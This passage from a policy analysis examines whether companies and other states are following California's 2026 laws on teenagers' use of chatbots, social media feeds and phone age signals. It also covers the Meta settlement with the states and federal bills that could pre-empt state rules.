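The risk of lawsuits also discourages companies from using different crisis protocols in different states. If a chatbot connected suicidal teenagers to a helpline in California but not in Nevada, a bereaved family in Nevada could tell a jury that the company already had a working safeguard. The argument is weaker for a two-hour limit, since its benefits are unproven.

### Apple and Google switch age signals on by region

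The age-range tools on phones are the most direct test of whether companies vary their products by jurisdiction. Merreot, in *California's New Social Media and AI Laws*, a law-firm commentary on the 2025 statutes, predicted that companies would often make technical changes such as the age signal nationwide "for the sake of engineering simplicity." So far, Apple and Google have come closer to varying these tools by jurisdiction.

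Apple's Declared Age Range API lets an app request a user's age category. An API is a standard way for one program to request information from another. Google's equivalent is the Play Age Signals API. At first, it returned data only where the law required Google Play to provide it, according to Biometric Update's *Google publishes guidance on Play Age Signals API*. The default age ranges in Google's tool match California's four brackets, but Utah and Texas had put the same ranges into law before California passed AB 1043, so the match is poor evidence of California's influence.

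Apple and Google quickly reversed course in Texas. After a judge blocked the state's app-store law in December 2025, Apple announced in *Latest News* that it would pause its plans there but keep the tools available for testing. Google also stopped its tool from returning live responses. Google later reported in *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* that age signals had begun for eligible Texans who created accounts after May 28, 2026. Signals in Brazil had started on March 17 under that country's own law.

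Apple took a similar approach in two other states. Biometric Update's *Apple updates Declared Age Range API* reports that Apple would start sharing age categories for new accounts on May 6, 2026, in Utah and on July 1 in Louisiana. Apple goes further in Brazil, Australia and Singapore, where since February 24, 2026, it has blocked downloads of apps rated 18+ unless it can confirm that the user is an adult, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*.

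The tools are spreading more widely than the legal duties. In Australia, a parent can choose to have Apple confirm a teenager's age range and pass it to apps, and Meta has begun using that signal. Developers who write code to read an age range for one state can reuse it in another, so California's launch in January should cost companies fairly little. It will add the largest state to a group that includes Texas, Utah and Louisiana, and the four together have almost a quarter of the US population. At some point, Apple and Google may decide that asking everyone for an age is simpler than keeping a list of states. That change would be a result of several states' laws, not just California's.

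Merreot noted that Google and Meta had publicly supported AB 1043. Meta wants the law to go further and require app stores to verify ages and obtain parental approval, which would put more of the work on Apple and Google.

### OpenAI and Character.AI acted before Adam's Law

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in early September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, and released them worldwide at the end of that month. The controls let parents set quiet hours and switch off memory, among other things. In January 2026 the company began using age-prediction software, which estimates from an account's activity whether the user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter content settings. This launch was also international, with the European Union to follow later. Adults mistaken for minors could restore full access by proving their age.

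Both changes came months before SB 1119 passed, and the parental controls came before even SB 243. The Raine lawsuit, the bad publicity that followed, and pressure from regulators are more plausible causes. The prospect of new laws may also have contributed, since California's legislature was debating chatbot bills throughout that summer.

CalMatters contrasted the broad support for SB 1119, the chatbot law, with the controversy over AB 1709. OpenAI was among SB 1119's supporters, which fits Vogel's theory. The company had already built much of what the law requires, so complying costs it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. But OpenAI may also have supported the law to avoid something worse, such as another bill like AB 1064. Its support did not commit it to applying California's rules elsewhere.

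SB 1119 will still require OpenAI to go beyond its original controls, which let parents restrict use and turn off memory. The law will require time limits and reduced memory by default. If OpenAI introduces the same defaults for teenagers in every state around July 2027, that would be good evidence of a California effect, unless another law had required them first.

Character.AI instead withdrew from part of the market. On October 29, 2025, 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243, it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited those chats to two hours a day, the limit later used in SB 1119. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and it applied the ban outside California too. SB 243 did not require operators to exclude minors, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. Character.AI was also facing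 lawsuits from several families.

### Meta's global changes and the toy removals

Meta introduced worldwide restrictions on teenagers' accounts and content before the September package. It began placing teenagers in restricted "Teen Accounts" in 2024. It had enrolled hundreds of millions of teenagers by the time it extended the accounts worldwide on Facebook and Messenger, Social Media Today reported. Meta introduced a stricter content setting for ages 13 and up in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in October 2025 and expanded it globally in June 2026, according to Mediaweek's *Meta expands Teen Accounts content settings globally* (2026).

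Meta's age checks have also spread beyond the United States. EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* reported on November 9, 2026, that Instagram would look worldwide for accounts that seem to belong to teenagers, even if they list an adult's birthdate. Meta had already introduced the system in four countries and announced its expansion to the European Union and Brazil in May, so the worldwide expansion may not have been a response to California's laws. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* described some of the more advanced checks, such as software that looks for signs of age in photos, as still limited to certain countries.

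European regulation is a strong rival explanation for Meta's age checks. On April 29, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook had not done enough to keep out children under 13. Meta published its update on age checks days later, and PPC Land's *Meta's AI can now spot underage users by their bone structure* (2026) argued that the timing was no coincidence. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta.

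Toy retailers acted nationally, but PIRG's safety tests and public pressure seem to have prompted them more than the law did. FoloToy changed its bear long before Newsom signed SB 867. The ban may still have made it easier for Amazon to accept removing AI toys for children nationally, since Amazon would have had to stop selling them to Californians on January 1 anyway.

| Company and change | Date | Where it applies | Relation to the September 2026 package |
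|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: parental controls | September 2025 | Worldwide | Before it |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chats for minors | November 2025 | Beyond California | Before it |
| OpenAI: age prediction | From January 2026 | Worldwide, with the EU later | Before it |
| Google: age signals | From March 2026 | Brazil, then Texas | Before it, under other laws |
| Apple: age categories for new accounts | May and July 2026 | Utah and Louisiana | Before it, under other laws |
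| Meta: stricter content setting | October 2025 to June 2026 | Four countries, then worldwide | Before it |
| Meta: settlement terms | Agreed in August 2026 | Participating states and territories | Before it |
| Meta: age estimation on Instagram | November 2026 | Worldwide | After it, but part of an earlier expansion |
| Amazon: removal of most AI toys for children | By early December 2026 | US site | After it, following safety tests |

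None of these companies appears to have said that its change was a response to the September package. That is not surprising, since the package was signed less than three months ago, and companies may be preparing changes for January without announcing them.

### The Meta settlement

Meta settled the states' lawsuit over Facebook and Instagram on August 26, 2026, eight days after the trial began. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that 47 states settled, 29 of which had sued in the federal case. A federal judge approved the $17.1 billion deal with those 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

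Meta (2026) put the settlement total at about $18 billion and listed 52 attorneys general, including those of Texas, the District of Columbia and three territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) does not list Texas, which may account for the difference between the two totals. Meta's list includes every state except Florida and New Mexico. New Mexico had brought its own case, in which a judge ordered some similar changes.

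The settlement requires product changes for all users under 18 and overlaps with several Californian laws.

| Feature | Meta settlement | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit | No general limit for social media; SB 976 sets one hour for a personalized feed by default |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | No such block |
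| Notifications | Muted during school hours and overnight, with exceptions such as direct messages | Similar limits in SB 976, blocked in court |
| "Like" counts | Hidden | Similar rule in SB 976, blocked in court |
| Personalized feed | Teenagers can choose a plain feed, and parents can require it | Banned under 16; requires a parent's consent at 16 and 17 |
| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this | Banned under 16 |

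Teenagers can still use direct messages after they reach the time limit. Meta must also show prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and improve how it finds users who lie about their age. An independent auditor will report to the states every year for five years.

The states negotiated limits on notifications and "like" counts similar to the SB 976 limits that courts had blocked on First Amendment grounds. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, quoted Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who considered the constitutional questions largely closed because Meta had consented. Ruane also worried that users whose access to information suffers may have no legal way to object. This is a drawback of making national rules by settlement, since the teenagers affected had no part in the negotiations.

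The settlement is much weaker than AB 1709 on feeds and autoplay. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that making the plain feed optional was a "major missed opportunity" because few users change default settings. Meta's figures give her some support. Mediaweek reported that nine in ten teenagers had stayed in the stricter content setting. But users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen it, so inertia is only part of the reason.

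Meta has accepted the settlement's terms, including letting teenagers decline a personalized feed, but is suing to stop AB 1709, which takes that feed away from everyone under 16. This suggests that Meta expects the ban to cost it more than the opt-out.

The settlement also gives Meta and the states reasons to bring in Meta's competitors. Meta will pay the states about $2.65 billion of the settlement for each of two companies, YouTube and TikTok, only if that company adopts a one-hour daily limit, a nighttime block and age checks, and pays a matching amount. That makes about $5.3 billion if both join. In that case, Meta's daily limit will also fall to one hour per app, and its nighttime block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

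Meta's *Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube to Join Us in Supporting Teens* (2026) called the terms a "new industry standard." Meta argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is a reasonable safety argument, but Meta also has a commercial interest, because it would lose those teenagers' time and attention to competitors. Vogel's theory predicts that a company that has already accepted a strict rule will lobby this way, although Meta's rule comes from a settlement.

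Bloomberg's *Meta’s Teen Safeguards on Facebook, Instagram Apply Only to US* (2026) reported that Meta's new restrictions will apply only in the United States for now. Meta's announcement refers more narrowly to participating states and territories, so teenagers in Florida and New Mexico may not get every change. Even a company that offers one app worldwide evidently finds it practical to vary teenagers' settings by country.

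The settlement makes it much harder to credit California's 2026 statutes with changes at Meta, because it came before the signing and binds the company in nearly every state. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta planned to introduce the new features within six months and that changes to age verification could take up to a year. Many of the changes will therefore appear around January 2027, when AB 1709 takes effect. If a teenager in Ohio sees a new time limit that month, it will come from the settlement, since AB 1709 contains no such limit.

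California still helped bring about the settlement. It was one of the leading states in the case, and its claims relied partly on its older laws against unfair competition and false advertising. AB 1709 was close to passage when Meta settled, which may have made a negotiated standard more attractive. But this does not show that companies are applying the 2026 laws' rules in other states.

Personalized feeds are a clearer test of whether companies will apply California's rules nationally, because AB 1709 has a requirement for these feeds that the settlement does not. If the courts let the law take effect, Meta could make the same changes for 15-year-olds in Ohio as for younger Californians, but it has little commercial reason to do so.

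## Are other states and Congress following California or overriding it?

Other states are passing laws that resemble California's, but hardly any copied the September 2026 package, because most acted first. California's influence is clearest on age signals, which Colorado and Illinois have adopted. Connecticut's and New York's chatbot rules are closer to AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, than to Adam's Law. Congress has not overridden any part of the package. The main children's bill to pass the House would let states keep stricter rules, but separate AI proposals could override parts of SB 1119.

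### How the state laws compare

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots and California the second, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that twelve states had such laws by September 1, 2026. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. All but New York and Rhode Island also imposed extra duties toward minors, and New York added those in a second law on October 28.

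The table compares some of these laws with laws on app stores and online services. A dash marks a point that public summaries leave unclear.

| Law | Who is a minor | Age method | Parental controls | Audits | Enforcers, including private suits | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 (chatbots) | Under 18 | Device signal, then SB 976's rules, or child settings for everyone | Time limits, memory, notifications | Every two years from 2029 | Attorney General, local prosecutors, injured children | January 1 and July 1, 2027 |
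| New York (chatbots, second law) | Under 18 | Several methods, one without government ID | — | — | Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado (chatbots) | Under 18 | "Commercially reasonable" estimate | Yes | — | Attorney General | 2027 |
| Georgia (chatbots) | Under 18 | Estimate, if the risk of sexual content justifies it | Yes | — | — | 2027 |
| Connecticut (chatbots) | Under 18 | No general duty to estimate | Yes | — | — | 2027 |
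| Nebraska (chatbots) | Under 18 | No general duty to estimate | Required under 13, based on risk for teenagers | — | — | 2027 |
| California, Digital Age Assurance Act | Under 18 | Unchecked age entered at setup | None | None | Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
| Texas and Utah (app stores) | Under 18 | The store verifies age | A parent approves downloads | — | Attorney General in Texas; private suits in Utah | 2026, with changes in Utah from May 6, 2027 |
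| South Carolina (online services) | Under 18 | — | — | Every year, published | Attorney General | February 5, 2026 |

In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said California and New York have the two most comprehensive chatbot laws. California relies more on procedures such as risk assessments and audits, while New York bans twelve broad categories of unsafe features, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Gluck thought New York's categories were so loosely defined that it was unclear when ordinary friendly conversation became a violation. SB 1119's rule on "excessive praise" is similarly vague, but California's list is more detailed.

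### Who copied whom?

The best evidence that other states are copying California is in their laws on age signals. Inside Privacy (2026), a law-firm blog, describes Colorado as following California's approach. Colorado's age signals begin on July 1, 2028, and companies get six more months to deal with older devices, the same interval as in California. Illinois has passed similar requirements.

Utah and Texas moved before California to make phones tell apps how old their users are. They passed their app-store laws in the spring of 2025, months before Newsom signed AB 1043, and Louisiana and Alabama have since adopted the same approach. All four laws require the store to obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, so they probably come from a common model. California's law is a milder alternative to that model.

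The chatbot laws have more than one source. Most, much like SB 243, cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska more broadly cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction." Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also have matching parental-control rules, with one standard for children under 13 and another for teenagers. These close matches suggest that those three states worked from a shared text other than California's.

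Connecticut bans companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This is essentially the same test as in AB 1064, a bill California rejected. New York's new law probably draws on AB 1064 too, since supporters of a stricter SB 1119 had pointed to a New York bill that built on AB 1064's language. New York's legislature had also passed its bill by August, before SB 1119 reached its final form. California may therefore have influenced these two states more through AB 1064 than through the bill it enacted.

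States can also pass similar laws in response to the same events. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A legislator who had never read SB 243 could have proposed a crisis protocol after hearing that story.

California borrowed its approach to social media feeds from New York, whose Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act became law in June 2024, three months before SB 976. The two acts define an addictive feed in almost the same words. AB 1709 adds California's own rule, a ban on these feeds for users under 16 even if a parent agrees. Inside Privacy found that some other states' 2026 social media laws bar certain features for teenagers, while others allow them with consent from the user or a parent.

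South Carolina was ahead of California on audits. Its 2026 law is the first age-appropriate design code to require annual reports by independent auditors. The reports go to the state's Attorney General and are public. California's SB 1119 requires an audit only every two years and keeps the full report confidential. The two laws cover different products, so SB 1119 didn't have to match South Carolina's law, but parents in South Carolina will get more information.

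California does seem to be the first state to ban AI toys, and no other state appears to have followed yet.

### Bills since September 2026

It is too early to tell whether other states will use the package as a model, as the legislators who wrote it hoped. Most state legislatures do not meet again until January, and no state bill introduced since September appears to borrow from SB 1119, SB 867 or AB 1709.

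A federal bill that looks similar to AB 1709 may not have been modeled on it. In late September, Representatives Erin Houchin, a Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, proposed to ban social media accounts for users under 16 and make platforms delete existing ones. Houchin had already proposed an under-16 ban before Newsom signed the package, as Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) shows. The new bill also resembles Australia's law more than AB 1709, which allows accounts without addictive features.

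Other states will have many opportunities to copy California in 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. If a new bill included a one-hour session limit or SB 1119's list of four "covered harms", that would be much better evidence that legislators had used California's text than a crisis protocol, which twelve states already require.

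### One app in Houston and Los Angeles

A company can comply with many of these laws at once. A company that satisfies the strictest rule on suicide protocols will usually satisfy the others. Laws on app downloads are harder to reconcile, because states disagree about what a parent should decide.

Suppose that in March 2027 two 15-year-old cousins, one in Houston and one in Los Angeles, want the same video app, which has a personalized feed.

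1. In Houston, the app store must verify the girl's age and get a parent's consent before she can download the app. If her father refuses, she cannot have it. If he agrees, the Texas app-store law lets her use the feed.
2. In Los Angeles, her cousin's phone sends the bracket "13 to 15," based on a birthdate that nobody checked. He can download the app without asking anyone. AB 1709 then requires the platform to turn off the personalized feed or delete his account, whatever his parents want.

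The Californian version of this app would be illegal in Texas because nobody verified the girl's age or got her father's consent. The feed in the Texan version would be illegal in California even with his consent.

A company that verifies everyone's age, asks parents for consent, and removes the feed might still not satisfy both states. In Texas, the app store tells the developer whether a parent has consented, while California's amended act bans requests for information that no law requires. A developer that asked for a Californian's consent record only because Texas demands it could break the California rule. Combining the two states' requirements would also make adults in Los Angeles prove their age to download a weather app. Separate versions make more sense, and Apple and Google already turn these tools on by region.

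The Texas law is in force while a court challenge continues, so this conflict is not hypothetical.

Chatbot companies may face a more direct conflict over records. Hochul said New York's law will stop chatbots from keeping sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health. California's SB 1119 requires operators to preserve some conversations about serious self-harm for at least three years. Unless New York makes an exception for safety records, companies could not comply with both laws using a single nationwide policy on storing these chats.

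### Trump's executive order and child safety

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. The order does not itself override any state law, as the National Law Review pointed out, but it directs federal agencies to pressure states in other ways. It is also less favorable to state child-safety laws than many summaries suggest.

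An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) directs two presidential advisers to draft a law that would pre-empt conflicting state AI laws. The draft may not propose pre-empting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, but that exception applies only to the draft. Other sections of the order create a task force at the US Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Neither of those sections has an exception for child safety.

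The task force could therefore sue over SB 1119, but it would need a legal argument independent of the order. The argument suggested in the order, that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, looks weak after the Supreme Court's ruling on California's pork law. The task force would have better First Amendment arguments against SB 1119's risk assessments and rules on chatbot replies. Suing to weaken a law named after a teenager who died would also be politically awkward for an administration that says it wants to protect children.

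The threat to funding is also open to challenge. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* that a president cannot change the conditions of federal grants after the fact. The threat does not seem to have deterred states. Six months after the order, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

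### What the bills in Congress would do to state laws

Congress is considering children's online safety bills and broader AI bills. The AI bills pose the greater risk to SB 1119.

| Proposal | Main content | Effect on stricter state laws | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | "Reasonable policies" against certain harms, parental controls, chatbot notices | Keeps them | The House passed it on June 29, 2026 |
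| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), Senate version | A duty of care in designing platforms | Disputed; a co-sponsor opposes any pre-emption | A Senate committee approved it on August 5; one senator later blocked a quick vote |
| Auchincloss app-store bill | Age signals from app stores; parents can block downloads | Unclear | A House subcommittee approved it in December 2025 |
| Houchin–Auchincloss bill | No social media accounts under 16 | Unclear | Introduced in September 2026 |
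| Obernolte–Trahan draft | A national AI framework | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years | Released in June 2026 |
| Senate AI draft | A duty of care for AI companies; power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Reported in September 2026 |

The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The version a House committee approved in March would have pre-empted state laws on similar subjects, Tech Policy Press reported. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed that version, then negotiated a compromise he called "a floor, not the ceiling."

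The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the final House text would displace a state law only if the two conflict, for instance because a company could not obey both. The text expressly preserves state laws that give minors greater protection. Its chatbot rules include advice to take a break after three hours of continuous use, as Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* described them in March. California's SB 1119 stops a child's session after one hour by default. A company can comply with both, so California's limit should survive. The federal rule looks more like SB 243's three-hour reminder, which California is about to drop for minors.

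The KIDS Act would be stricter than California law in one respect. Its chatbot provisions would apply if a company "should have known" that a user was a minor, which includes cases where a reasonably careful company would have found out. California's Digital Age Assurance Act usually lets a developer rely on a signal that the user is an adult. Under the KIDS Act, a chatbot company could not safely ignore strong hints that the person using a parent's tablet was 12.

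The Senate debate is mostly about the duty of care. KOSA would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression, while the House bill would require only reasonable policies. A Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). It advanced a bill on AI chatbots in the same session, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. But when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass KOSA without a recorded vote, Senator Rand Paul objected.

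Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported Senator Maria Cantwell's warning that the House bill's pre-emption clause would have prevented landmark social media cases in California. Her warning seems inconsistent with the final text, which preserves state tort and product liability law. A more plausible risk is that platforms would cite their compliance with a weak federal standard to persuade juries that they had been careful.

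### Could an AI law override Adam's Law?

In June 2026, the White House offered to support KOSA and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Children and Screens (2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's sponsor, was negotiating with the White House over state AI laws. The effect of such a deal on California would depend on whether it kept the executive order's exception for child safety. Without that exception, Congress could pass a child-safety law that removed some of the country's strictest protections for children who use chatbots.

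How much of California's legislation Congress would override depends on the wording of the federal bill. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would ban state laws on AI development for three years. SB 1119's time limits would probably survive because they govern how a company offers a finished product, but its requirement to assess a new chatbot before release is closer to a rule on development. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the September Senate draft would override state AI laws more generally, which makes it a greater threat. AB 1709 and the age signal are less exposed to both drafts because they are not mainly about AI.

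The KIDS Act contains no language pre-empting state AI laws, but Politico reported after the House vote that Senate Republicans were expected to take up pre-emption.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after most of California's laws take effect, and bills that have not passed by then will expire. The annual defense bill is one of the last opportunities to pass legislation before that deadline. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the Senate version includes a measure that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. The measure would add to the remedies in AB 1946.

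Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin have also proposed to stop companies from forcing cases of online harm to minors into arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act makes it hard for California to do this itself.

### The Federal Trade Commission's chatbot inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, the same day California's legislature passed SB 243. The agency is using its power to demand information from companies for a study without first accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC says the inquiry covers how companies test their chatbots for safety, limit harm to children and warn parents about the risks.

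The FTC had not released the report as of June 23, 2026. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that it could give lawmakers evidence to weigh against anecdotes and high-profile incidents, and that it would guide the agency's enforcement. Such evidence could help California. SB 1119 lets operators keep their risk assessments private, so the FTC may be able to publish industry-wide findings that the state cannot. The report will not create new duties for companies.

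### One national rule or many state rules?

The Trump administration makes the main case for a single national rule. In its order, it argues that 50 different sets of requirements are hard to follow, especially for startups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. Large technology companies want much the same thing, and Politico called pre-emption of state AI laws "a major Silicon Valley priority."

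Differing state laws do burden startups more than large companies. Reading twelve chatbot laws costs a five-person company about as much as it costs OpenAI, which can spread the expense over far more users. A national rule would also protect children in states that have no chatbot law, but a federal minimum would be enough for that, and it would let California do more. Under such a minimum, companies would still have to deal with different state laws. The law firm Pillsbury warned its clients not to expect the KIDS Act to create a single national standard.

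Pallone, Cantwell and Blumenthal disagree about the House bill, but all three want states to remain free to go further, as do advocacy groups such as PACT. PACT's *Trump’s AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States* argued that a "minimally burdensome" national framework would leave AI almost wholly unregulated. The record supports their caution. Congress has been deadlocked for years over children's online safety, while states have passed a dozen chatbot laws in about two years.

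Differences between state laws could also show which rules work. From July 2027, researchers could compare teenagers in California, where chatbots have daily time limits, with teenagers in states without such limits. That would be far better evidence than lawmakers had when they chose the limits. But the comparison needs data that SB 1119 does not require companies to publish, and it would fail if companies applied California's limits everywhere, because no unaffected group would remain.

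Some groups object to both state and federal rules. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Roll Call that the KIDS Act would give both levels of government "unprecedented power" over the internet. For such critics, a national rule could be worse than a bad state law because it would leave no state with a different approach.

The case for uniform rules is stronger for age signals than for chatbot behavior. Phones and app stores work better with a common technical standard, and the conflict between Texas and California forces companies to build two systems for the same task. Nobody yet knows how a chatbot should talk to a lonely 15-year-old, so there is more to gain from letting states try different rules.
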